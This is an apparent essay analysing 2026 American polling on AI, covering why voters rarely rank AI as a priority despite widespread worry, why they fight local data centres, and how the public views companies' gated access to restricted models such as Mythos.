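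But where voters had the chance to act on data centres, they approved 40 of 41 ballot measures limiting construction, including an outright ban in Ohio, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). The article also presents an original survey of 1,000 adults from August, in which 65% opposed data centres in their own communities. Asked to explain why in their own words, opponents most often cited the environment (28%), followed by quality of life (15%), a broad distrust of AI and its industry (13%) and utility bills (10%).

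Only one of those four reasons is about AI itself. A voter who opposes a data centre because it will drain the local reservoir would presumably object just as much if it had nothing to do with AI. The ballot measures show that people will vote on something connected to AI when it affects their town, but they're poor evidence that dangerous capabilities have become a voting issue.

### Do people who expect extinction make AI a priority?

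People who think AI will probably wipe out humanity might be expected to put it near the top of their list. The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters allows a rough check. Besides the 27% who thought extinction from AI likely, Jain reported that 6% put AI among their top two issues, and that 25% thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. Subtraction gives the rest:

| | AI in top two | AI not in top two | Total |
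|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Everyone else | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7% of voters who think AI will probably end humanity (2 in 27) put AI among their top two issues, compared with about 5.5% of other voters (4 in 73). Believing that extinction is likely seems to make almost no difference to whether someone treats AI as a leading issue.

The calculation is imprecise, however, because it depends on a small difference between two rounded numbers. The 27% could be between 26.5% and 27.5%, and the 25% between 24.5% and 25.5%. The group that expects extinction and also ranks AI could therefore be between 1% and 3% of voters.

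People who expect extinction could be anywhere from half as likely to three times as likely as other voters to rank AI in their top two. At the low end, 3.8% of them do, against as many as 7.5% of other voters. At the high end, 10.9% do, against as few as 3.4%. But The Argument described the 25% as "exactly one-quarter". If that means 25.0%, the range narrows, from slightly less likely than other voters to a little over twice as likely.

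Sampling error adds to the doubt. The 2% is only about 60 people. Even if the percentages were exact, the gap between 7% and 5.5% would have a margin of error of about two points, which is as big as the gap. The poll can't establish that expecting extinction affects how people rank AI, but it can't rule out a moderate effect either.

Even allowing for rounding, at least 89% of the voters who called extinction likely left AI out of their top two. Calling extinction likely is therefore a very poor guide to what someone wants politicians to work on. But The Argument's headline that these people "don't care" goes too far, because a voter who put AI third, after the cost of living and health care, would count as not caring.

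Most of the 6% of voters who rank AI among their top two problems probably don't expect it to kill everyone, though this is based on rounded figures. They may care more about jobs or data centres. Persuading more people that extinction is likely might therefore do little for AI's ranking. If the share of voters who believe it doubled to 54%, and believers and non-believers each ranked AI at the same rate as before, the share with AI in their top two would rise from 6% to about 6.5%.

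## Why does a widespread worry stay low on people's list?

People who worry about AI may still leave it off their list of priorities for several reasons. They may only be able to worry about so many things at once. The harm may seem remote, they may see nothing they can do about it, or they may have given up trying. They may also like using AI.

Most of the research on these explanations concerns other risks. Psychologists have studied remoteness mainly with climate change. The work on fear without a remedy comes from health campaigns, and the work on giving up comes from online privacy. The direct evidence on AI is mostly one set of experiments on whether worries about it crowd each other out, and some surveys comparing people who use AI with people who don't. A good explanation also has to account for the midterms, when voters who hardly ever name AI as a problem approved almost every measure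 to limit the data centers that run it.

### A limited pool of worry, or of attention

*Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (Weber, 2006) argues that people have a finite pool of worry, so when one worry grows, others shrink. Its main evidence is an experiment in which Argentine farmers rated from 0 to 10 how much they worried about politics, the weather and climate, the price of supplies and the price of crops. They then did the same for a second scenario, which differed only in that a seasonal forecast predicted a bad year. Their worry about the climate rose, but their worry about politics fell, although nothing about Argentine politics had changed.

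COVID-19 was a much bigger test, because it gave almost everyone a serious new worry at the same time. In *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and in June 2020, three months into lockdown. On three of four measures, people thought climate change was as serious as before. On the fourth, how serious it was for them and their families, the average fell by only 0.10 on a five-point scale. Asked which was the bigger threat to the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19. But people in Britain were talking about climate change less. The share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% to 0.064%.

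Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found the same split between attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried about it more, they paid less attention to climate change but didn't worry less about it. The researchers concluded that attention may well be finite, but that there is little evidence that worry is.

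Some studies do find that worry falls. In *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a ‘finite pool of worry’*, Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022) found a small drop in concern about the climate among a panel of 7,998 Norwegians during the pandemic. In *The impact of Ukraine’s war outbreak on green preferences in Europe*, D’Ecclesiis, Levi and Patriarca (2025) compared people in nine countries interviewed shortly before and shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Worry about climate change was about a tenth of a standard deviation lower afterwards, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to roughly the 46th. That drop is far too small to explain the gap between Americans' concern about AI and how rarely they name it as a problem.

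Among people living through the war, the pattern was the opposite. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) analysed a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians from autumn 2023. Of those who said the war had changed their lives completely, 56% were highly worried about extreme weather, compared with 44% of those it had affected least. There was no pre-war survey to compare this with, and some people may give high answers to every question, so the result doesn't prove that war makes people worry more about the climate. But if people had a fixed amount of worry, the most affected Ukrainians should have been the least worried about the weather.

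*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether worries about AI crowd each other out, in three experiments with 10,800 people. Some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others saw headlines about its present-day harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they didn't consistently reduce worry about harms such as bias and misinformation. Results from one experiment weakly suggested a reduction, but the larger follow-up didn't find one.

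American polls support the same conclusion. Worry about petrol and energy prices rose steeply during 2026, but the share of people who thought AI was advancing too quickly hardly changed.

So people can probably go on worrying about AI whatever else happens, but they can't keep every worry in mind at once. This fits the gap between concern and salience well. However, limited attention implies only that most worries will rank low. Attention would be just as limited if AI were at the top of the list and the cost of living at 1%, so something else has to explain why AI ranks low.

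### Harms that seem far away

One possible explanation is psychological distance, meaning how far something feels from a person's life here and now. The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman set out the theory in *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010). An event can feel distant because it is far away in time or space, because it is unlikely, or because it happens to other sorts of people. People tend to think about distant events in the abstract, and an abstract danger gives them less reason to act.

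An AI catastrophe seems a remote possibility to most people. Participants in experiments by Hoes and Gilardi thought existential harms were less likely in the next ten years than harms such as misinformation, though they expected both to have about the same impact if they happened.

It is much less clear whether distance keeps people from acting, and most of the debate has been about climate change. *Climate Change From a Distance* cites several studies in which concern falls as the problem feels more remote. But these studies can't separate cause from effect, because people who already care about the climate may come to see the problem as close. Experiments are a better test, but their results are inconsistent, according to *Distance to climate change consequences reduces willingness to engage*. A literature review by van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023), *The psychological distance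 of climate change is overestimated*, found little evidence that distance is a major barrier. Most people already think climate change is happening now and nearby, and making it feel closer doesn't reliably lead them to do more.

The best evidence on the other side is a tournament reported in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), which compared 11 interventions in 63 countries. It had 59,440 participants, far more than most experiments in this field. According to *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging*, one of the interventions that reduced distance did the most to convince people that climate change threatens society, and another, which linked people to future generations, did the most to increase policy support. These results are compatible with the review, because reducing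 distance can be the best of the 11 methods and still have a weak effect.

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps people write a story about their own lives in an imagined future, with an AI model suggesting the next few words. In one experiment, 1,007 people were randomly assigned to write about waiting 14 months to see a specialist because of cuts to science funding, read a professionally written story about medical research, or write about something unrelated. Another experiment, the closest to the dangers of restricted AI models, used the same design with 894 people and a cyberattack on satellites.

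Writing about their own lives made people feel closer to both problems than reading did, by almost the same amount (0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations). But it raised support for protecting satellites by 0.54 standard deviations and support for science funding by only 0.16. The increase for science funding wasn't statistically significant when compared with unrelated writing. An issue can evidently feel closer without people wanting much more done about it. Part of the difference may come from the longer and more sensitive set of questions in the satellite experiment. Familiarity may also matter, since in the science experiment only people who knew little about the subject changed their views on funding.

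If the same is true of AI, vivid stories should raise concern more about an obscure danger, such as a cyberattack on the water supply, than about a familiar one, such as job losses. The distance explanation also predicts that people will worry more about AI hacking than about AI causing human extinction, because hacking already happens. In the ABC, Post and Ipsos poll, people worried more about hacking by a wide margin.

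Psychological distance explains less well why people leave a worry off their list of top issues. Hacking is close by every measure of distance, yet people still don't name it. Most voters who expect extinction also leave AI out of their top two issues. They can't be doing so because they think extinction is unlikely, although some may think it is centuries away.

### Fear without a remedy

Marion, the invented survey respondent, was very worried about criminals using AI to break into hospitals, but couldn't think of anything to do about AI risk. Kim Witte's *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992) describes what may happen next, in a theory called the extended parallel process model. Someone who hears a warning judges how bad the danger is and how likely it is to reach her. She ignores the warning if neither judgment frightens her. If she is frightened, she then judges whether she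 can do anything useful.

Psychologists call that second judgement efficacy, and it has two parts. EP Groningen, a group of environmental psychologists, explains them with the example of a vegan diet. A person may doubt that she could keep to one, or she may doubt that it would help the climate. In Witte's model, someone who is confident on both points tries to control the danger, while someone who isn't tries to control her fear by avoiding the subject, deciding that the warning is exaggerated, or getting annoyed with whoever gave it.

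Marion can install updates on her own laptop, but she can't secure a hospital's network. The model therefore predicts that more frightening news about AI hacking will make her less inclined to read about it. It also predicts that giving her something useful to do would lead her to act on the same fear.

The second of these predictions has better support than the first. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) pooled results from 127 papers with about 27,000 participants. It found that frightening messages worked better when they also told people what to do, but it found no circumstances in which they backfired, even when they offered no remedy. Most of the papers concerned personal health, where people can usually at least see a doctor. Hardly anyone can do anything comparable about a restricted AI model, so the results may not carry over.

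Some indirect evidence about AI counts against avoidance as a general explanation. Hoes and Gilardi found that catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more dangerous, whereas avoidance would have made them dismiss the threat, though a few headlines on a screen aren't very frightening. People who controlled their fear by playing down the danger would presumably also play it down to pollsters, but three-quarters of Americans readily tell pollsters that AI could threaten human survival. Avoidance might still explain why they don't think about it afterwards.

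### Giving up

Resignation is a different response to having no remedy. Nora Draper and Joseph Turow described it in *The Corporate Cultivation of Digital Resignation* (2019), an essay about online privacy. Resigned people still want to control what companies know about them, but feel unable to. They recognize the problem, yet click "accept" because they expect the company to get the data anyway.

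In an earlier survey of American internet users, reported in *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (Turow, Hennessy and Draper, 2015), 58% agreed both that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them and that they had come to accept having little of it. Most respondents considered it unfair to trade data for discounts, contrary to companies' usual claim that people do so gladly. Yet people who knew more about how marketers use data were more likely to accept a discount for their data in a realistic scenario. Information alone may therefore fail to rouse the public, because some people may learn how little say they have and conclude that there is no point in objecting.

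Draper and Turow also argued that companies encourage resignation, for example by writing privacy policies in jargon that few people can follow. Critics can respond that jargon has other causes, such as the way lawyers draft documents, and that the public may have become resigned without anyone intending it. Either way, the theory explains how people can worry for years without acting and still be consistent.

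For AI, the evidence is suggestive. *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply, Annenberg survey finds* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports that 68% of Americans said in summer 2026 that the government had done too little to regulate AI. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) cites a January Fox News poll in which only 36% were confident that the federal government could regulate it properly. If both polls describe the same public, at least 32% of people think the government has done too little and lack confidence that it can regulate AI properly (68% plus the 64% who weren't confident, minus 100%), and the true overlap could be much larger.

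That combination could reflect resignation, but it could just as well reflect ordinary scepticism about the government. In 2023, before most of the current AI news, 39% were confident, so the figure has barely changed in three years, even as models got faster. To test this properly, researchers would need to ask the same people whether they want a say over AI companies' decisions and whether they have accepted not having one, as Turow's team did for marketers.

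Attitudes to privacy give some reason to think that people are resigned about AI too. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether AI would do more good or harm in 13 areas, respondents were most pessimistic about personal privacy and data security. The share expecting harm exceeded the share expecting benefit by 63 percentage points, compared with 46 for jobs. Yet people have not fought over privacy nearly as much as they have over data centres.

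### Using AI every day

More than half of American employees now use AI at work at least occasionally, and people tend to fear familiar things less. Weber notes that daily exposure to a risk makes it seem less dangerous, which is one reason nuclear engineers worry less about nuclear power than the public does. People who use AI also get benefits from it that they can weigh against the danger.

People who use AI more think better of it. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about AI's effect on the United States over the next decade, 54% of people who hadn't used it in the past month expected a negative effect, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users. Similarly, *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) reports that 26% of people who were optimistic about AI's effect on society used it frequently, compared with 13% of those who believed it was a big risk to society.

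Neither survey shows that using AI makes people less worried, because worried people may avoid using it. Trends over time suggest that any calming effect is weak. Since 2021, AI use has spread enormously, especially among young people, while adults under 30 have become much more concerned about AI. Rutgers also found that daily users were almost as worried as everyone else.

The Annenberg and Rutgers results probably differ because the survey questions differ. Annenberg asked people to weigh good against bad, so a heavy user who values AI's help can answer "positive" and still be as worried as anyone else. Using AI seems to increase the benefits people see more than it reduces their fears.

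It also teaches people about some risks and not others. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, gave 960 Americans scenarios in which an imaginary chatbot went wrong. Participants were widely aware of failures that show up in a chatbot's answers, such as made-up facts, but often unaware of failures that begin with the developer's choices about design and release, such as how the chatbot collects data.

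People who use a chatbot every day will probably become more alert to mistakes in its answers, but they won't learn whether a related model can break into a bank's computer systems. Anthropic's classifiers seldom interrupt an ordinary session, and its users normally see no other sign of the abilities the company is holding back. They therefore have little reason to think about AI's dangerous capabilities, even if daily use makes them worry more about its errors.

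### Why people fight data centres and not hacking tools

People treat AI's various harms very differently, which makes it possible to compare these explanations. Polls in October 2026 found that 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers and 66% of adults opposed new data centres. When asked, people are nearly as worried about dangerous capabilities. In the ABC, Post and Ipsos poll, AI hacking ranked above job losses as a concern.

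People act on their opposition to data centres without a pollster's prompting. More than 530 counties and municipalities have restricted or banned them, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll*, and the governors of New York and Texas have paused projects. By contrast, no county has voted on who may use Mythos 5.2.

A general fear of AI doesn't explain the fight over data centres. In the surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61% in about four months, while the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country stayed at 39%. Heavy users of AI were also about as opposed to data centres as people who never used it. Data centres differ from AI's other harms in at least three ways that could matter:

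| | Job losses | Data centres | Dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a cost that people can see? | Sometimes, though a layoff can have several causes | Yes, in electricity bills, water and land | Rarely, unless an attack succeeds |
| Is there a local decision to fight? | Seldom, because employers decide separately | Yes, over permits, zoning and ballot measures | No |
| Is it clear who loses? | Yes, workers in particular trades | Yes, the people nearby | Not beforehand |

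People's views shift measurably when they can see a cost. In a Politico poll early in 2026, 37% of Americans supported a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23% when the question added $5 a month to their energy bills, and to 12% at $50, according to Draeger. This is the clearest evidence for any of the three, because only the price changed. Five dollars is very little compared with the damage a successful attack on a power grid could do, but people can picture it on a bill.

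Bills can't fully explain the opposition, though. In the survey that Talking Points Memo presented, opponents cited the environment far more often. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (2026) reported that the share who thought data centres mostly bad for the quality of life nearby rose from 30% to 49% between January and August, the biggest change in that period. People don't seem to need much technical knowledge to form such views. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* reported in June that few people claimed to know a lot about the subject.

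A local decision gives people a way to act on their worry. Suppose a company wants to build a data centre half a mile from Marion's house. A neighbour tells her about it, the council holds a hearing, and a dozen angry residents might well change the result. Marion has never written to anyone about AI, but she goes to the hearing. She is as afraid of hackers as she was before, but there is no hearing where she can raise that fear.

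Differences between rural and urban opinion offer some support for this. According to Pew Research Center, companies plan to build most new data centres in rural areas, and the share of rural Americans who think data centres are bad for the environment rose by 18 points between January and August, compared with 10 points in cities. But rural people also face more of the drawbacks, so their larger shift could be due to either local decisions about data centres or the drawbacks they can see. City dwellers also became more critical of data centres, though most of them had no local project to oppose.

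Job losses from AI help show whether people organise because there is a clear loser or because there is a local decision to fight. It is easy to say who loses when AI replaces workers. Ron Theusch, the truck driver who spoke to the AP, could name his own trade, but he had no decision to fight. Job losses have caused a great deal of worry but, so far, nothing like 530 local bans. A clear loser seems to be enough to make people worry, but they seem to need a decision they can influence before they organise.

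Jobs also show the limits of psychological distance, because many voters take the threat to jobs seriously without feeling it personally. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their own jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier but far below the 84% of voters who saw AI as a threat to American workers. Most people who expect harm to workers apparently expect it to happen to someone else. People make the same assumption about climate change, according to *Values interact with psychological distance and eco-anxiety to promote climate engagement*.

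Efficacy explains the contrast best, because people have acted on the AI issue they can do something about. Resignation also fits, but only as resignation about particular decisions rather than AI as a whole, since the public expects little from federal regulation of AI yet turned out to vote against data centres. Distance explains why people fight a nearby data centre sooner than a hypothetical attack, but not why so many worry about other people's jobs. Limited attention and daily use don't explain the contrast at all, since limited attention applies equally to every issue and heavy users of AI oppose data centres as much as anyone. This ranking is tentative because there are only three harms to compare. Data centres combine a visible harm, a local decision and clear losers, and any of these might matter less without the others.

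People who succeed in opposing data centres may not move on to AI's other dangers. Weber describes a single action bias, in which people worried about a risk take one step against it and then stop, apparently because the step relieves the worry. For example, farmers who could store grain were less likely to irrigate or sign up for crop insurance. They may have needed those protections less, so the evidence isn't strong. But if the bias applies to AI, a voter who has helped ban data centres in Ohio may feel that she has done her part about AI, even though the ban doesn't make hacking tools safer.

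## Why does control over restricted models draw so little attention?

No pollster appears to have asked the public about Mythos, Project Glasswing or gated access, the practice of giving a model only to selected users. People who call the public indifferent to gated access are inferring it, mostly from how rarely anyone names AI as a problem at all. They may be right, but people who never bring up gated access may still object once they hear about it. The lack of polls is also weak evidence of indifference, because pollsters ask about what interests their clients and editors, who may have overlooked the subject too.

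Two surveys from June 2026 come closest to measuring public opinion on control over restricted models. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June, just after Fable 5 went on sale. It mentions the restriction of Mythos as background, but its findings are about testing models before release. Voters preferred required government review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%.

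A week later, the survey firm Verasight (2026) polled 1,690 adults while the government's order kept both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Of these adults, 81% would let the federal government block the release of any AI system deemed risky, but only 30% trusted the government more than developers such as Anthropic to judge whether a model is safe for the public. At least 51% of the sample (81% minus 30%) therefore supported the power to block without rating the government as the better judge. These views are compatible, since a person can want a second check from a government she only partly trusts. But the phrase "deemed risky" also makes the power hard to oppose.

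Neither survey establishes what people think of gated access. It differs from blocking a model entirely because some people can still use the model, and someone has to choose them. A voter could support blocking and still ask why JPMorganChase has a model that is too dangerous for her. A useful poll would include separate questions on whether people have heard of gated access, whether they approve of it and who should choose the users, with "don't know" as an option.

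### What people know about the companies

Just before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, about half of American voters hadn't heard of Anthropic. In *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026) asked 2,187 registered voters in mid-March which companies on a list they had heard of. Google and Amazon each got 96%, OpenAI 74%, Anthropic 47% and xAI, which makes the Grok models, 15%. Only 1.8% ticked Moros, a made-up company on the list, so few people were guessing.

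Ticking a name on a list is easy, and many of the 47% may not have known what Anthropic makes. On the other hand, the share has probably grown since March, and someone can hear that a company has built a dangerous hacking tool without remembering which company. Democrats were 20 points more likely than Republicans to have heard of Anthropic, and people with postgraduate degrees were 26 points more likely than those with at most a high school education.

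People are also forming opinions, mostly unfavourable, about those who run AI. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked whether the people and organisations leading AI development represent the respondent's interests, and offered "don't know enough" as an answer.

| | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Represent my interests | 5% | 5% |
| Do not represent my interests | 37% | 47% |
| Don't know enough to say | 54% | 46% |

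Among people who answered yes or no, about nine in ten said no both times. Since the share saying yes didn't change, most of the increase in "no" seems to have come from people who previously had no view. They don't seem to feel better informed about AI itself, as the share claiming to know a great deal or a good amount about it was 47% in 2025 and 45% in 2026.

If opinion on gated access developed the same way, telling people about it would create more critics than supporters. Opinion might not develop that way, because people can feel that Anthropic doesn't represent them and still be glad that it kept a hacking tool away from criminals.

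### Whom people trust to decide

Polls differ widely on how far Americans trust companies to make decisions about AI. Anthropic (2026) published a survey of 51,993 people that YouGov conducted in November and December 2025, before Mythos. Only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how the technology is developed and used, the lowest share for any institution listed. But in Fathom's summary of polling on what Americans want from AI policy, *AI Governance*, 61% trusted tech companies to govern AI. Two polls of registered voters fall in between, one by Fox News in December 2025 and the other in Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026).

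| Whom the question named | Poll | What it measured | Companies | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Anthropic, late 2025 | Trust to make decisions about AI | 15% | 20% (federal) |
| Leaders of AI companies | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | At least some trust | 24% | – |
| AI companies | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Should lead on safety standards | 24% | 62% |
| The tech industry | Fox News, December 2025 | Should oversee AI | 28% | 61% (states, Congress and president combined) |
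| The tech industry | Fox News, May 2026 | Should have a great deal of responsibility | 54% | 51% (federal) |
| Tech companies | Fathom | Trust to govern AI | 61% | 51% (federal agencies) |

Every question about "AI companies" produced a lower figure than every question about "tech", perhaps because "tech" makes people think of Apple and Amazon, whose products they have used for years. Anthropic and OpenAI hold the restricted models discussed here, so the lower figures are probably the better guide.

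The questions differ in other ways too. People can give the industry a great deal of responsibility without trusting it, just as they hold polluters responsible for cleaning up. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording, in which the company-led option had companies judging whether they met their own standards. That description probably reduced support for the companies.

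The government does better than the companies in some of these polls, but people don't trust it much. Independent experts came first in both surveys that included them as an option, with 43% in Anthropic's and 71% in Fathom's.

One academic survey, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026), did ask 2,000 American adults in spring 2025 whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. Respondents could choose the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight or "none of the above". The most common answer was "none of the above". The researchers treat this as having no opinion, but it could just as easily mean that people had considered the options and trusted none of them, so the result doesn't show whether the public has thought about the question.

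Among people who chose an option, more than half picked one of the two partnerships. Respondents also rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI on a ten-point scale. Each extra point was associated with about 23% higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above", and about 9% lower odds of choosing private firms. So the people who care most about oversight seem to be the least willing to leave powerful models with companies, although the survey took place a year before Mythos.

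### Why people may not find out

Gated access is hard to notice because Fable's classifiers seldom interrupt ordinary customers. Its consequences are also hard to see. Suppose the hospital near Marion, the invented survey respondent, has a two-person IT department and has never applied for access, while the bank across the street runs Mythos on its own code and fixes dozens of flaws. Marion can't tell the difference unless somebody attacks the hospital. She also can't tell when she benefits, for example when her laptop installs an update for a flaw that a restricted model found.

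The events of June are a rough test of this explanation. Every customer who relied on Fable 5 must have noticed when it disappeared, yet the share of Americans who named technology as the country's most important problem didn't rise. So a restriction can be visible without becoming a public issue, though most people weren't using Fable, and those who were could switch to another model.

People may not care much about access even when asked about it. When Fathom asked respondents to rate twenty principles for a good future with AI, 90% called child safety "very important", compared with 43% for community input into decisions about AI, 40% for cheaper AI for schools and non-profits, and 36% for public AI infrastructure. But these items are about sharing the benefits of AI, and missing out on a subsidised chatbot is a much smaller grievance than being left exposed to hackers.

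Finding out about gated access also takes effort, and the economist Anthony Downs explained in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) why voters often don't put effort into learning about political issues. One vote almost never decides an election, so a voter who studies an issue can expect almost nothing in return for the work. Economists call staying uninformed for this reason rational ignorance.

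Suppose Marion would need five hours to work out who may use which model and why, and values her time at $20 an hour. Suppose better rules would be worth $10,000 to her, and her vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding whether the country gets them. She would spend $100 worth of time for an expected gain of a tenth of a cent.

The calculation changes if Marion cares about other people. If better rules were worth $10,000 to each of 340 million Americans, the same tiny chance would be worth $340,000, which would easily justify five hours of reading. But reading about Mythos could affect her vote only if the candidates differed on gated access, and even then she might vote based on health insurance instead.

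Downs's argument applies to nearly every national policy, so it can't explain by itself why gated access gets less attention than other issues. It is relevant here because the details are hard to follow. Anthropic and OpenAI have eight levels of access between them and have changed their arrangements repeatedly since April. But rational ignorance is a much better explanation for why people don't master these details than for why they haven't heard the basic fact that companies keep some AI for selected users. Learning that fact takes a few seconds, and people pick up many such facts without looking for them.

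People may also avoid learning about an issue because it seems too complicated. In *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance* (2012), which reports five studies on energy, the environment and the economy, the psychologists Steven Shepherd and Aaron Kay argued that such issues make people feel dependent on the government to handle them. Depending on a government they distrust is uncomfortable, so people come to trust it more, and then avoid information that might undermine that trust.

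In one small experiment, Canadians read either a simple or a complicated description of the economy. Those who read the complicated one felt more helpless, trusted the government more to manage the economy and were less keen to learn about it. In another study, Americans who felt most affected by the recession avoided information that cast doubt on the government's ability to manage the economy, but didn't avoid positive information.

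Gated access is complicated, so the theory could apply, but it also requires people to come to trust the authorities, and the polling points the other way. In a March Quinnipiac University poll, only 13% of Americans said the government was doing enough to regulate AI, and 74% said it wasn't. People who had no view of AI's leaders also seem to have moved towards distrust, whereas deference would have moved them towards trust.

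This doesn't refute the theory, because complexity could raise trust a little from a very low level. Researchers could test it by giving half of a sample a one-sentence account of gated access and the other half the full list of access levels. They would then measure trust in the authorities and offer everyone an article on the subject. If Shepherd and Kay are right, the people who got the full list would trust the authorities more and take the article less often.

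### Why people who know may not object

Some people presumably know about gated access and think it looks responsible. Americans say they want caution, and a company that limits who can buy its best hacking tool appears cautious. In a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9% preferred speed.

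Older polling suggests that people distrust wide release in particular. The AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* reported in September 2023 that voters opposed open-sourcing powerful models (publishing them for anyone to download and alter) by 47% to 23%. About three in ten took neither side, and models have changed greatly since then. The question also named no alternative to open release, so the result can't show that people wanted companies to choose the users.

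People can think better of a company because of what it refuses to do. In the open-ended interviews in Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words*, several respondents spoke well of Anthropic because of its stance on military and surveillance uses. The same people might well approve of the limits on Mythos, although those limits are a different kind of refusal and several respondents don't amount to a trend.

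People who approve of restricting a model might still dislike Anthropic choosing who can use it. The public prefers required review to voluntary review, and government-led standards to company-led ones, both by wide margins. Verasight also found that 43% of Americans thought AI firms design the regulations they propose to benefit themselves. Anyone with that suspicion could see gated access as a marketing stunt or a favour to large customers. A single survey question about approval of gated access would not separate people's opinion of the restriction from their opinion of who controls it.

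Others may object to this control but see no better alternative. AP-NORC's September poll found that 67% of adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI and that few thought either party had an advantage on the issue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reported in May that two-thirds of Americans doubted the government would ensure appropriate use, and that large majorities in the same poll thought AI companies were encouraging the use of AI to gain more power for themselves.

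So someone who distrusts Anthropic, the White House and open release has no obvious side to join. When Marion answers "I suppose so" to a question about companies choosing who gets access, she may mean that she can't think of anyone better. The problem isn't new. GovAI (2019) reported that Americans trusted tech companies more than the government to manage AI. If Anthropic's survey is a fair comparison, the companies have since lost that lead, and the government has gained little from their loss.

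Distrust of every option explains why people don't campaign, but it is a weaker explanation for why they don't notice, because people often closely watch institutions they distrust. Most people would also accept some arrangements. Americans told CBS News in September that companies and the government should manage AI together, and 86% told Quinnipiac University Poll that they supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. At present, though, the companies mainly choose who gets access to restricted models, with some help from the government.

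Restricted access is hard to notice, and that probably matters more than any of these opinions about it. People have to know that some models are restricted before they can think the restriction is responsible or want someone else to be in charge.

### Does gating put too much power in a few hands?

Critics of gated access argue that it gives a few companies power that nobody agreed to give them. For more than three years after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, anyone with a few dollars could use roughly the best model on the market. Once companies start restricting models, the gap between the models insiders can use and those available to everyone else may widen with each generation.

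An organisation that holds a restricted model can benefit even if it uses the model only for defence, because its systems will be well protected while a rival's may still be vulnerable. Some critics also worry that a company with a lasting lead could keep its best model to itself and run businesses that nobody outside could compete with, or give start-ups access in exchange for a large share of their equity. Ordinary people would have no say in this, and by the time they objected they might have lost the economic and political power to change it.

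The critics exaggerate how open things used to be. OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 for months in 2019, and developers normally test models before customers can use them. Events since April don't entirely support the critics either. The public had to wait only about two months for Fable 5. Restrictions on hacking and biology don't stop anyone from using Fable to start a business, so a company would need much broader restrictions to take over whole industries. But the critics are right that the companies decide who may use the strongest hacking tools, and that an organisation they turn down can't vote them out.

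Defenders reply that wide release would have been worse. The blogger thezvi argued in *Claude Mythos* in April that selling the model to anyone with a credit card would have given attackers unknown flaws to exploit in essentially all software. Thezvi added that Anthropic could have exploited those flaws itself and chose not to. Thezvi acknowledged relying on Anthropic's word, but reasoned that the world's biggest technology and security firms had joined the project and that a bluff would quickly have backfired.

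That is a good argument for the restriction, but it doesn't answer the complaint about consent. If Anthropic had great power and declined to abuse it, the public's safety depended on Anthropic's choice. The blogger Thezvi saw this difficulty too. After writing that "we" could later decide whether to widen access, he remarked that who counts as "we" had become an interesting question.

Defenders also argue that a few holders are easier to oversee than millions. The June shutdown supports this argument, because the government had to deal with only one company, and Anthropic could turn both models off for everyone. If Anthropic had published the models for download, no order could have recalled the copies.

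The same episode shows the danger that a government able to stop a model with one letter can also do it for bad reasons. It could also take the tools and use them for its own attacks, which thezvi hoped it wouldn't try. The advantage may not last, because if many companies soon have models like Mythos, as Anthropic expects, officials will have to oversee all of them, including companies that may not want to restrict anything.

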